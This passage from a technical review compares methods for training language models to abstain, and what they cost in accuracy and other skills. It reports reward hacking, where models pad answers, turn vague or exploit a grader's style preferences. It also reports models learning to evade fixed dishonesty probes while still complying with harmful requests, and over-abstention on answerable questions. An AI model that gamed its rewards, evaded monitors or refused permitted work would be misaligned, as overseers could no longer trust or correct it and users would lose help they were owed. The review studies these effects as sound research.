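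These averages rule out a collapse in response quality, but not smaller losses. A drop of 0.06 could mean that 6% of the responses each lost a point, or that just under 1% went from good answers to useless refusals. It could also be noise. If ratings vary by about 1.5 points from one request to the next, the difference between two averages over the test's 1,320 requests has a standard error of about 0.06, as large as the biggest of these changes. The requests also required little factual knowledge, so the model had few occasions to abstain.

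Chen and colleagues ran a much broader set of tests on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. They compared their binary reward with VeriScore, a continuous reward. The binary reward is zero if a response contains even one contradicted claim. VeriScore splits a response into claims and measures the fraction that the retrieved documents support. The averages in the last row also include the two forced-answer tests.

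| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B, binary | 8B, VeriScore | 4B before | 4B, binary | 4B, VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 54.7 | 53.9 | 42.2 | 41.7 | 43.0 | 38.4 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 18.7 | 17.9 | 14.9 | 12.6 | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 87.2 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 86.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 62.4 | 66.4 | 61.4 | 60.9 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 92.8 | 93.4 | 92.2 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
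| Minerva (mathematics) | 80.7 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 83.5 | 86.1 | 83.4 | 85.5 | 84.6 | 84.5 |
| MBPP (code) | 67.4 | 67.6 | 66.9 | 65.7 | 65.0 | 66.2 |
| Average of all ten | 61.6 | 62.2 | 59.6 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 57.5 |

The average benchmark score hardly changed with the binary reward, but with VeriScore the 8B model lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which response is better. The two chat tests accounted for about four-fifths of the fall in its average. The binary reward also improved accuracy more, so the loss with VeriScore wasn't necessary for greater accuracy. In long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the binary reward and to 40.6% with VeriScore.

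Long answers get worse first because a factuality reward applies to every claim in them. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, a five-claim answer is free of errors 77% of the time and a twenty-claim answer only 36%. A model can therefore get a higher reward by writing shorter or vaguer answers, without learning anything. Chat judges give such answers lower scores because they grade on relevant detail and completeness. Mathematics solutions and short programs contain few claims that a web page could contradict, so the reward creates little incentive to change them. Chen and colleagues add that their training prompts overlapped little with mathematics and code.

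VeriScore also rewards padding. Suppose the documents support nine of a response's ten claims. Adding ten obviously true claims raises the reward from 90% to 95%, while the binary reward stays at 0 until the error is removed. Chen and colleagues warn of correct but irrelevant statements and of generalities that replace useful details, and their example from the VeriScore model shows the latter.

The binary reward removes the incentive to pad, but a short, vague response can still earn full marks. The KL penalty has to keep the answers detailed. Nor is a binary score sufficient in itself. Chen and colleagues tried three other rewards, all of which had problems:

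- Paying 1 for any VeriScore above 0.5 still lowered general performance, because the score remained sensitive to writing style.
- Paying for the share of claims that no document contradicted led the model to write correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.
- Having the grader rate factuality from 0 to 10 let the model exploit the grader's preference for certain styles.

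They credit their own reward's success to combining a binary score with a judgment of the whole response.

A chat score can also stay level while users get fewer facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, studied a related kind of training that removes unfamiliar facts from the target texts. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, has five steps:

1. Split each target response into separate claims.
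2. Write five questions about each claim that requires knowledge.
3. Have the untuned model answer each question twice.
4. Keep the claim if at least two questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce an answer that contradicts it.
5. Rewrite the response without the other claims, or replace it with a refusal if too little remains.

In reported results, abstention fine-tuning largely preserved general capabilities in Qwen3-4B and OLMo 3 7B. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B on the same prompts. Each test asks about 500 people or things.

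| Test | Training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Ordinary | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| WildHalu (varied topics) | Ordinary | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |

On biographies, the number of supported claims halved, while unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. Both models made about ten supported claims per biography they wrote, so most of the drop in supported claims came from biographies that the abstention-tuned model refused to write. Becker and colleagues found that it mostly refused subjects about which the ordinary model made things up, although on WildHalu it also refused some well-known subjects.

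### Instruction following

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. With the binary reward, Chen and colleagues' 8B model lost 2.0 points and their 4B model lost 1.4. The benchmark has 541 prompts, so these losses amount to about 11 and 8 prompts. They could be noise, though both scores fell.

A control without any reward for factuality did far worse. Chen and colleagues rewarded both models for overall response quality, as rated by a language model. IFEval scores fell by 5.0 points at 8B and 11.8 at 4B, and GSM8K scores fell by more than 4 points at both sizes. False claims in long answers became slightly more common. Reinforcement learning can therefore harm instruction following without teaching abstention, so a fall in scores after abstention training doesn't by itself show that abstention was the cause.

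### Reasoning and mathematics

With the binary reward, GSM8K and Minerva scores stayed within 2 points of their starting values at both model sizes. BIG-Bench Hard scores rose by 4.0 points for the 8B model and fell by 2.4 for the 4B model. These opposite changes are better evidence of differences between training runs than of an effect of learning to abstain.

*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of abstention training on the same benchmarks and reported error margins. Their method, CASAL, builds a steering direction into the model's weights. It compares the average hidden states for questions the model usually gets right with those for questions it usually gets wrong, then trains part of a single layer to push the hidden states of the two groups further apart. The other methods used LoRA. MT-Bench rates multi-turn conversations out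 of 10.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | GPQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 ± 0.3 | 77.5 ± 1.2 | 33.3 ± 0.3 | 7.38 ± 0.06 |
| Supervised | 67.9 ± 0.2 | 75.7 ± 1.2 | 32.8 ± 0.3 | 7.44 ± 0.13 |
| Preference training | 68.0 ± 0.3 | 78.2 ± 1.1 | 31.4 ± 0.4 | 7.39 ± 0.15 |
| GRPO | 67.7 ± 0.4 | 76.7 ± 1.2 | 31.9 ± 0.2 | 7.44 ± 0.11 |
| CASAL | 68.0 ± 0.4 | 77.0 ± 1.2 | 33.2 ± 0.3 | 7.57 ± 0.08 |

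The changes on MMLU and GSM8K are within the noise. On GPQA, preference training lowered the score by 1.9 points and GRPO by 1.4, several times the stated margins. Those margins look too narrow, because a test with only a few hundred questions normally has a standard error of at least 2 points. The losses could still matter, because the starting model scored only 8.3 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and a loss of 1.9 points is nearly a quarter of that lead.

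The same models got worse by more on factual questions whose answers they had known. Supervised training lowered accuracy on known PopQA questions from 91.1% to 82.9%, but MMLU accuracy by only 0.1 points. GRPO raised the refusal rate on known TriviaQA questions from 7.9% to 17.8%. In these experiments, the models mostly got worse on questions similar to those used in training.

Training a model on unanswerable mathematics problems lowers its performance in mathematics itself. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used a language model to make competition problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. They replaced 10% of the problems in an ordinary reinforcement-learning run with these altered ones. The model being trained earned a reward only for answering a solvable problem correctly or for responding "I don't know" to an unanswerable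 one.

The four models declined far more unanswerable problems after training, although the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed on mathematics. The next table gives accuracy on solvable problems, with ordinary reinforcement learning first and the mixed training second.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90 → 88% | 90 → 85% | 80 → 80% | 83 → 79% |
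| MATH-500 | 70 → 70% | 72 → 72% | 70 → 70% | 43 → 40% |
| Olympiad problems | 25 → 23% | 25 → 23% | 23 → 22% | 11 → 9% |
| Minerva | 24 → 22% | 23 → 19% | 17 → 17% | 17 → 19% |
| AMC23 | 55 → 47% | 57 → 50% | 57 → 47% | 15 → 12% |

Scores fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons, did not change in five and rose in one, with an average loss of about 2.7 points. The large drops on AMC23 are imprecise because it has only 40 problems, even though Song and colleagues averaged eight runs. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single figure. The baseline is a model that had already improved through mathematics training, so a model that scores below it may still score above the starting model.

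Raising the share of unanswerable problems to 50% lowered accuracy more. Average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53%. Part of the loss may come from having fewer solvable problems to practice on, and some may come from faulty training data. When Song and colleagues checked a sample of the altered problems, 13% failed to meet their standard. If some of those were still solvable, the reward trained the models to decline problems they should have answered.

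The published scores don't show how often the models declined solvable problems. Li and Gu (2026) did measure this in *AbstentionOPSD*. They instructed a frozen copy of each Qwen3 model to answer answerable questions and abstain on the rest, then trained the uninstructed model to match the copy's word probabilities. Ten updates on one problem about the cost of a payphone call, unanswerable because the initial rate was missing, changed the model's behavior on mathematics, history and science questions. The table also shows a version trained once on 1,120 problems, about two-fifths of them solvable.

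| Model | Training | Solvable problems answered correctly | Solvable problems declined | Unanswerable problems declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 90.6% | 0% | 47.0% |
| | One problem | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |
| | 1,120 problems | 90.0% | 0.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 92.1% | 0% | 47.8% |
| | One problem | 89.1% | 2.6% | 85.9% |
| | 1,120 problems | 91.5% | 0.3% | 79.0% |

The test includes 340 solvable problems. After training on one problem, the 4B model solved 12 fewer and declined 11, while the 8B model solved 10 fewer and declined 9. New abstentions can therefore explain nearly the whole loss, and there is little sign that the models reason worse. Li and Gu's analysis of the weights is consistent with this. At the start of training, the update had a cosine similarity of only 0.05 with one that would improve solutions to solvable problems. The two directions are nearly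 unrelated, so a small update should neither help nor harm those solutions much.

How far abstention spreads depends on the training problem. Li and Gu trained the 4B model separately on six other unanswerable problems. Two had little effect. The other four raised abstention on unanswerable problems to between 80% and 83%, but the models also declined 2.9–6.8% of solvable problems, and accuracy on solvable problems fell to between 80.3% and 88.2%. The payphone problem had the best overall score of the seven, so training on a different one would probably do more harm. Longer training on a single problem also makes the models decline more hard science questions from GPQA, where a gap in the model's knowledge resembles a missing premise.

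Abstention can spread to general tasks even when the training questions have no missing premises. Gao and colleagues found that Llama, after training with TruthRL's reward on factual questions, also declined many BIG-Bench Hard problems. Chen and colleagues found nothing comparable. In the factual tests, they told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, but they followed the official procedures for the general benchmarks, which may explain the difference. If a model abstains mainly when prompted to, those benchmarks would not reveal the problem. A developer who adds a standing instruction to abstain should therefore repeat the general tests with that instruction in place.

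### Coding

Most of the evidence on coding comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested models on two benchmarks of short programs. With the binary reward, the 8B model gained 2.6 points on HumanEval and 0.2 on MBPP, while the 4B model lost 0.9 and 0.7. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 2.6-point gain amounts to about four more problems solved. Training with VeriScore, which greatly harmed chat performance, lowered neither coding score by more than a point at either model size.

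This kind of training therefore seems unlikely to have a large effect on short programs. It could affect longer programming work more, because the model has to decide repeatedly whether it knows enough about a library or an existing program to continue. A slightly greater tendency to stop would have more chances to cause a failure, and neither benchmark tests for that.

### Choosing which checkpoint to report

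Researchers choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, to report from a training run. Chen and colleagues set a rule to stop training if any of ten benchmarks fell by more than 10%, and they reported results on the same ten. Their results therefore show that developers can reduce hallucinations without serious damage if they monitor the abilities these benchmarks test, but not that an unmonitored run would avoid damage.

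The stopping rule also complicates the comparison between rewards. The reported VeriScore model is 23% below its starting score on AlpacaEval, and the 4B model trained on its own most factual responses is 35% below on ArenaHard. Either the rule didn't apply to these models, or the reported checkpoints had already broken it. If Chen and colleagues applied the rule only to the binary-reward model, part of that model's advantage comes from the rule.

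*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) illustrates a stronger form of selection. It describes training Qwen3-14B against probes that detect dishonesty in the model's hidden states. The paper concerns a model contradicting its own beliefs under pressure, not abstaining because it lacks knowledge. In one example, a user demands an article proving that *T. rex* never existed, and Qwen3-14B, before this training, writes it.

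At each step, the model writes responses, the probes score its hidden states, and an update pushes those states toward what the probes classify as honest. The researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed. In a parallel experiment on harmful requests, models had learned to evade fixed probes while still complying with the requests. On 100 prompts from MASK, a test of whether models contradict their stated beliefs, Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

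The researchers measured general performance by averaging MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval scores relative to the starting model. They then chose the most honest checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the starting model's performance. The reported checkpoints therefore retain general performance partly because they were selected for it. The average can also hide an uneven loss, because a model that falls by 15% on one of the three tests and holds steady on the others still keeps 95%.

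Choosing the checkpoint with the best score can also make a model appear to meet a limit that it misses, even when researchers report the score accurately. If the limit is 95% of the starting performance, and 20 checkpoints all truly retain 93%, measured with independent errors of about 2 percentage points, each has a 16% chance of scoring 95% or more. The chance that at least one does is 97%. The effect is usually weaker in practice because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and reporting its score on another.

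### How small a loss these tests can detect

Several common benchmarks are too small to detect a modest loss, even without selection. The table gives rough 95% margins for the difference between two scores, assuming independent samples and one attempt per problem. Testing both models on the same problems, or averaging several attempts, narrows the margins somewhat.

| Benchmark | Problems | Score assumed | Margin for a change |
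|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 85% | about 8 points |
| IFEval | 541 | 87% | about 4 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 93% | about 2 points |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 68% | about 1 point |

An unchanged MMLU score is therefore fairly strong evidence that a model has kept the multiple-choice knowledge the benchmark tests, while an unchanged HumanEval score is much weaker evidence about coding. These margins cover only the choice of problems, not the variation between training runs. Estimating that variation requires training with the same method several times. Chen and colleagues give one score per model and benchmark, so their table can't be used to estimate it.

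The named models in these tests have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The tests cover school mathematics most, and cover tool use, long documents and languages other than English little or not at all. Larger models might lose less capability. Li and Gu found that the two larger Qwen3 models lost less than the smallest during longer training, but three sizes from one family are too few to predict what would happen in a much larger model.

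## Ablations of training choices that protect other abilities

Abstention training can make a model answer fewer questions correctly and perform worse on unrelated tasks. The best evidence on which training choices limit this damage comes from ablations. Researchers have used them to test how to select training examples, how closely to hold the model to its starting point, and how to order the training stages. There is much less direct evidence for two common recommendations: training only a few added weights and mixing in ordinary instruction data.

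### Contradictory labels

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) traces over-abstention to two conflicts in the training labels.

In a static conflict, similar questions have opposite labels. Suppose a model names the capital of Benin correctly in six of ten samples and the capital of Togo in four of ten. With a 50% threshold, the training target for the Benin question is still the answer, while the target for the Togo question becomes "I don't know". The model's hidden states for the two questions are nearly the same, so an update that encourages abstaining on one encourages it on both. Zhu and colleagues use four "I don't know" examples for every answer, so the model may well stop naming either capital.

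A dynamic conflict arises when a label goes out of date during training. Suppose practice on other questions raises the model's score on the Togo question from four in ten to eight in ten. The target is still "I don't know", so the model learns to withhold an answer it has come to know. To see how often this might happen, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MMLU questions it answered most accurately and confidently. The probability it gave the right option rose on 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 50%. This figure includes small rises, such as from 10% to 12%, so it overstates how many answers became known.

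Their method, CRaFT, selects training questions to avoid both conflicts:

1. Measure the model's accuracy and certainty on each question. For open questions, certainty is the similarity of ten sampled answers. For multiple choice, it is how far the model concentrates its probability on one option.
2. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on the questions with the highest accuracy and certainty, then measure accuracy again.
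3. Drop every unknown question on which accuracy rose or stayed the same.
4. Keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest, and fine-tune the original model on them.

In the example, the Benin question would probably drop out because the model's samples disagree, and the Togo question because practice improved the answer.

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The usual recipe is R-Tuning with "I don't know" as the target for missed questions.

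| Training | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 66.8% | 33.2% |
| Usual recipe | 63.9% | 21.6% | 45.4% | 13.2% |
| Dropping improved questions only | 62.1% | 18.4% | 43.0% | 11.2% |
| Selecting by certainty only | 57.5% | 15.3% | 49.1% | 18.0% |
| CRaFT (both) | 53.3% | 9.6% | 43.5% | 10.9% |

CRaFT usually made the models abstain more, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a remedy for over-abstention. Across two Llama models and four question sets, it gave both fewer right answers and fewer wrong answers than the usual recipe in seven of eight comparisons. Step 4 is a likely reason, because it resolves the conflict over borderline questions largely by removing the ones whose target was an answer, so the model is not trained to answer when it is only fairly sure.

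The same step tends to leave out unknown questions to which the model gives the same wrong answer every time. CRaFT therefore does little to train the model to decline questions where it makes its most confident errors. Steering also mostly failed to remove these errors.

CRaFT's advantage over the usual recipe depends on how heavily the score penalizes errors. Zhu and colleagues' score equals the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with the wrong share multiplied by the starting model's ratio of right to wrong answers. Withholding answers at random therefore scores zero. On MMLU, Llama-3 started with about two right answers for each wrong one, so each error cancels about two right answers. CRaFT scores 34.0 by this measure, and the usual recipe scores 20.4. If each error cancels only one right answer, the scores are 43.7 and 42.3.

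Selecting by certainty alone did not reliably help either. It improved the score for Llama-2 on TriviaQA but lowered it for Llama-3 from 18.8 to 12.8.

### Selecting examples by their gradients

*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the successor to CRaFT, uses the model's gradients as well as its answers. An example's gradient describes how training on that example would change the weights. *GRAIT* uses these gradients to calculate two scores for each "I don't know" example.

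The first score, refusal influence, measures how well an example's gradient matches the average gradient for abstaining on unknown questions. GRAIT keeps the examples with the highest refusal influence. The other score, stable influence, is refusal influence minus the example's match with the average gradient for abstaining on known questions. Examples with higher stable influence get more weight in training.

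Suppose one example's match is 0.90 for unknown questions and 0.85 for known ones, while another's is 0.85 and 0.70. Both teach abstention, but the second spreads less of it to known questions, so its net score is 0.15, compared with 0.05 for the first. At the setting Zhu and colleagues used, that difference gives the second example about seven times the weight.

They compared GRAIT with the earlier methods, using LoRA throughout. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

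| Training | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 63.9% | 21.6% | 56.6% | 28.3% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 57.8% | 27.7% |
| GRAIT | 50.4% | 6.9% | 55.3% | 18.3% |
| GRAIT without the weights | 49.6% | 7.0% | 54.3% | 18.3% |
| GRAIT without gradient selection | 64.1% | 21.4% | 57.5% | 28.7% |
| GRAIT with randomly chosen known questions | 61.4% | 20.5% | – | – |

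On TriviaQA, GRAIT gives 10 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the usual training method and only 1.3 fewer right ones, so it is clearly better at selecting which answers to withhold. On MMLU, it gives 14.7 fewer wrong answers but also 13.5 fewer right ones.

The weights are the part of GRAIT meant to prevent over-abstention. They raised the share of correct answers by 0.3 to 1.7 points in all eight combinations of model and question set, with little change in errors.

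Selection matters far more. Besides using gradients, GRAIT keeps only the known questions that the model answers most accurately. When Zhu and colleagues chose the known questions at random and kept the rest of the method, the MMLU results were almost the same as with the usual recipe. Much of the benefit may therefore come from clearly separating known from unknown examples, which does not require calculating gradients.

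The examples that most increased abstention on unknown MMLU questions also tended to increase it on known ones, with a correlation of 0.886. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their selection method can reduce over-abstention but not eliminate it.

### Staying close to the starting model

Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty while keeping their binary reward. At a strength of 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative responses. These contained fewer false claims, but the model did worse on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval. At 0.003, responses stayed informative and the model maintained its AlpacaEval performance.

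The binary reward gives a vague sentence and a detailed, accurate page the same score, but in theory even a weak penalty should keep training from favoring the vague sentence. The optimal solution to the training objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty strength, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Two responses with the same reward therefore keep their original probability ratio for any β.

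In practice, training changes a model's general habits rather than adjusting each response separately. Writing less is an easy habit to learn, and it makes contradictions less likely. A stronger penalty does more to counteract this habit.

The experiment doesn't establish that a penalty strength of 0.003 is safe for other models. Chen and colleagues' main run on Qwen3-8B used 0.001, the strength that failed in the ablation, yet its AlpacaEval score fell by less than a point. They don't name the model used in the ablation. It may have been the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose main run used 0.003, or early stopping may have protected the 8B run. The penalty also doesn't reliably prevent a collapse into total abstention.

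### Fresh responses or a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning usually scores responses the current model has just written (on-policy training), so it avoids the dynamic conflict that CRaFT describes. Offline training instead uses a dataset collected beforehand.

Chen and colleagues compared supervised and preference training on Qwen3-8B, rating responses by their share of supported claims (VeriScore). For supervised training, they had the model write eight responses to each prompt and trained it on the most factual one. For preference training, they used the pair with the largest difference in factuality, provided the lengths differed by less than 10%, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to write less.

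The offline methods did little harm to general abilities, but they reduced incorrect claims less than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training lowered the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 60.9%, and preference training lowered it to 53.4%. Each lowered the average over the ten general benchmarks by 0.4 points. Reinforcement learning with VeriScore lowered the share of incorrect claims to 40.6%, but it also lowered the benchmark average by 2.0 points.

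On-policy training therefore doesn't protect general abilities by itself. It also lets a model exploit a poor reward more thoroughly. Chen and colleagues had no offline version of their binary reward to compare, because building an offline dataset is inefficient when many prompts yield eight responses with the same score.

The TruthRL experiments provide better evidence that fresh data helps. Preference training with new response pairs each round improved results for up to three rounds, but this test measured only factual answers, not other abilities.

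### The order of training stages

Developers often want a model both to admit ignorance and to refuse harmful requests. Son and colleagues tested whether the order of the two kinds of training matters. They used CRaFT to teach models to admit ignorance, and FalseReject to teach them to refuse unsafe requests while still answering harmless ones. They fully fine-tuned all the models with the same settings. The table gives accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark.

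| Training | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 65.5% | 69.0% | 62.6% | 71.2% | 47.6% |
| Knowledge only | 65.5% | 42.3% | 70.8% | 37.5% | 65.2% | 45.2% |
| Safety only | 57.4% | 50.3% | 67.5% | 71.1% | 56.7% | 50.9% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8% | 66.6% | 70.5% | 70.1% | 69.6% | 51.8% |
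| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6% | 35.3% | 61.5% | 60.2% | 60.3% | 45.3% |
| Both, shuffled together | 55.4% | 52.3% | 64.3% | 61.6% | 62.5% | 46.3% |

Knowledge training followed by safety training beat the reverse order in all six comparisons, by 6 to 31 points, and beat the shuffled version every time. It also preserved more factual accuracy on TriviaQA, where Llama's score fell from 63.1% to 57.5% with knowledge training first and to 42.2% with safety training first.

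In the same table, CRaFT by itself lowered GSM8K accuracy by 23 points for Llama and 25 for Qwen, while their MMLU scores rose slightly. The original CRaFT experiments tested only factual and multiple-choice questions, so they couldn't have revealed the drop in mathematics accuracy. The scores don't show whether the models declined the mathematics problems or got them wrong.

Son and colleagues suggest that when safety training comes first, it suppresses answers in general before knowledge training can make the model more selective. The evidence is mixed. Safety training alone raised Llama's abstention rate on TriviaQA from 17% to 32%. But it lowered refusals on a set of harmless prompts from 26.4% to 12.4%, whereas knowledge training alone raised them to 59.6%.

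Another explanation is that the last stage has the most influence. Llama refused 15.2% of the harmless prompts when safety training came last and 74.8% when knowledge training came last. FalseReject includes examples of answering harmless requests, which could undo over-abstention from the earlier stage. If so, the benefit has little to do with safety, and ending with ordinary helpful conversations might work just as well, though Son and colleagues didn't test that.

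They also chose the order using these same benchmarks and report a single result for each combination. Choosing the order this way can exaggerate a small advantage, but it is unlikely to explain large differences in the same direction across three model families.

### Training fewer weights

Developers often recommend LoRA to limit damage because it leaves the original weights unchanged. The CRaFT and GRAIT papers happen to test this. Both trained the same Llama models on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, but CRaFT used full fine-tuning for this task and GRAIT used LoRA.

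| Model | Training | LoRA, right | LoRA, wrong | Full, right | Full, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary | 55.5% | 44.5% | 48.6% | 44.5% |
| | Usual abstention recipe | 52.2% | 35.9% | 41.3% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 60.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 38.1% |
| | Usual abstention recipe | 56.6% | 28.3% | 45.4% | 13.2% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, models trained with LoRA kept 5 to 7 more right answers per 100 questions than fully fine-tuned models and made about as many errors, which suggests that LoRA did less damage. With abstention training, they kept about 11 more right answers but also made 15 to 18 more errors. Llama-3's accuracy on attempted questions was 66.7% with LoRA, almost the same as before training, and 77.5% with full fine-tuning. LoRA may therefore have preserved answers mostly by teaching less abstention. Other settings, such as the learning rate, may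 also have differed between the papers, and neither paper tested unrelated skills.

A developer can go further and leave the answering model unchanged. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) freeze the original weights, add LoRA matrices, and attach a small output layer (a confidence head) that estimates the chance of a correct answer before the model writes one. The head first learns to predict how often the model's sampled answers agree, which requires no answer key, and then learns from a smaller set of graded answers.

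The head for Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 560,000 questions in the first stage and 1,000 graded questions in the second. It ranked questions the model would get right above those it would get wrong about 84% of the time, compared with 73% without the first stage.

Ni and colleagues chose this design to protect the model's original abilities, citing evidence that full fine-tuning can harm question answering. They assumed it would do so, but didn't compare it with a fully fine-tuned model. If the system turns off the LoRA matrices before it writes an answer, the original weights produce that answer, so training can't have changed it. If the matrices stay on, training could have changed the answer.

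The safest version for other abilities, a head trained on the frozen model without LoRA, gave less accurate confidence estimates. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) similarly reports, from six base models, that updating the hidden states with LoRA was important for good uncertainty estimates.

### Mixing in ordinary instruction data

Another common recommendation is to mix abstention examples with ordinary instructions and good replies, so that training still covers the model's other skills. None of the experiments described here tests this directly. Son and colleagues' shuffled version combined two refusal training sets rather than mixing abstention examples with general instruction data.

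The nearest comparison is Song and colleagues' experiment with a larger share of unanswerable mathematics problems, which lowered accuracy for two of the models but also left them fewer solvable problems to practice on. A direct test would train two models on the same abstention examples, add ordinary instruction data for one of them, and check that both abstained equally well. Otherwise, the added data might preserve other skills only by weakening the abstention training.

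### Rewriting influential examples

A developer can alter a few examples in the model's general training data instead of adding a separate abstention dataset. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested which examples to alter and how. They used influence functions, which estimate how giving a training example slightly more weight would change a chosen behavior. The behavior they chose was abstaining on 300 unanswerable questions.

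They selected two groups from 64,000 training examples, the 1,600 with the most positive estimated influence on abstention and the 1,600 with the most negative. They then trained models with one group deleted, given double weight, or rewritten so that each reply became a general statement of uncertainty. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen examples.

Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, sometimes in the opposite direction from the influence estimate. Rewriting the replies, which trains the model on the desired behavior instead of only removing the undesired example, reliably increased abstention. In OLMo2-7B, rewriting the examples with the most negative influence raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined from 46.9% to 63.3%, while rewriting random examples raised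 it to 50.2%.

The method also increased over-abstention. The share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that were justified fell from 77.0% to 67.7%. The model still chose correctly between answering and abstaining on about 70% of all questions, so the new mistaken abstentions roughly canceled out the new justified ones.

There is little evidence that choosing influential examples protects other abilities. Luo and colleagues ran general benchmarks only on the 1-billion-parameter model. Its GSM8K score fell from 38.7% to 36.2% after training on influential examples and to 35.5% after training on random ones, while its scores on commonsense and science questions changed little. Replacing the replies with generic statements of willingness to help lowered the GSM8K score by a similar amount. The loss may therefore come from replacing useful replies with stock phrases, or from noise, rather than from learning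 to abstain.

### Which measures have the strongest evidence

The ranking below concerns how well the evidence shows that a measure protects existing answers or skills, not how much it reduces errors.

1. **A separate confidence model, with the answering weights unchanged.** The protection follows from the design, provided the original weights write the answer. The system can still withhold correct answers.
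2. **Knowledge training before safety training.** The advantage is large and appears in three model families, although the final stage's practice at answering may matter more than the order itself.
3. **Giving more weight to examples that spread less abstention.** GRAIT's ablation shows a consistent benefit for known answers, but a small one.
4. **A stronger KL penalty.** The ablation changes one setting and the mechanism is plausible, but the evidence covers one reward and one chat benchmark.
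5. **LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.** The comparison comes from separate papers, and LoRA also taught the models less abstention.
6. **On-policy training.** It keeps the labels up to date, but its effect on other skills depends on the reward.
7. **Selecting examples by certainty, or rewriting influential ones.** Both can increase abstention effectively, but neither has shown a clear protective benefit.
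8. **Mixing in ordinary instruction data.** The idea is reasonable, but the experiments here include no direct comparison.

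## Observations of released models

A new release usually changes many parts of training at once, and outsiders know only some of the changes. Tests of released models therefore can't isolate the effect of abstention training as an ablation can, but they can show whether a highly capable model can also abstain often. They also cover much more capable models than the experiments do.

### Accuracy and abstention in 20 models

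*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have a false premise, some have no known answer, and many lack a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. Few are unanswerable because of gaps in the model's own knowledge.

Its main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Pointing out a false premise or asking for the missing fact also counts as abstaining. Accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right. Llama 3.1 8B judges whether each response is an abstention, and its judgments matched those of human graders 88% of the time. The judge's prompt includes the correct label for each question, which could bias its judgments.

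Model size had little effect on abstention. The chat versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had accuracies of 70%, 74% and 74%, and recalls of 66%, 64% and 68%.

Across all 20 models, the correlation between average accuracy and average recall is about 0.45. It falls to about 0.2 without two base models that had no chat training and scored poorly on both measures. The correlation also varies by dataset. More accurate models abstained more on school mathematics problems with missing information, but less on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained.

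Over-abstention was rare on this benchmark. On most datasets, nearly all of the models' abstentions were on questions that deserved one.

### Reasoning training

Developers train reasoning models to write out long chains of thought before answering. Two of the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested are reasoning versions of other models they tested, which allows a comparison before and after reasoning training.

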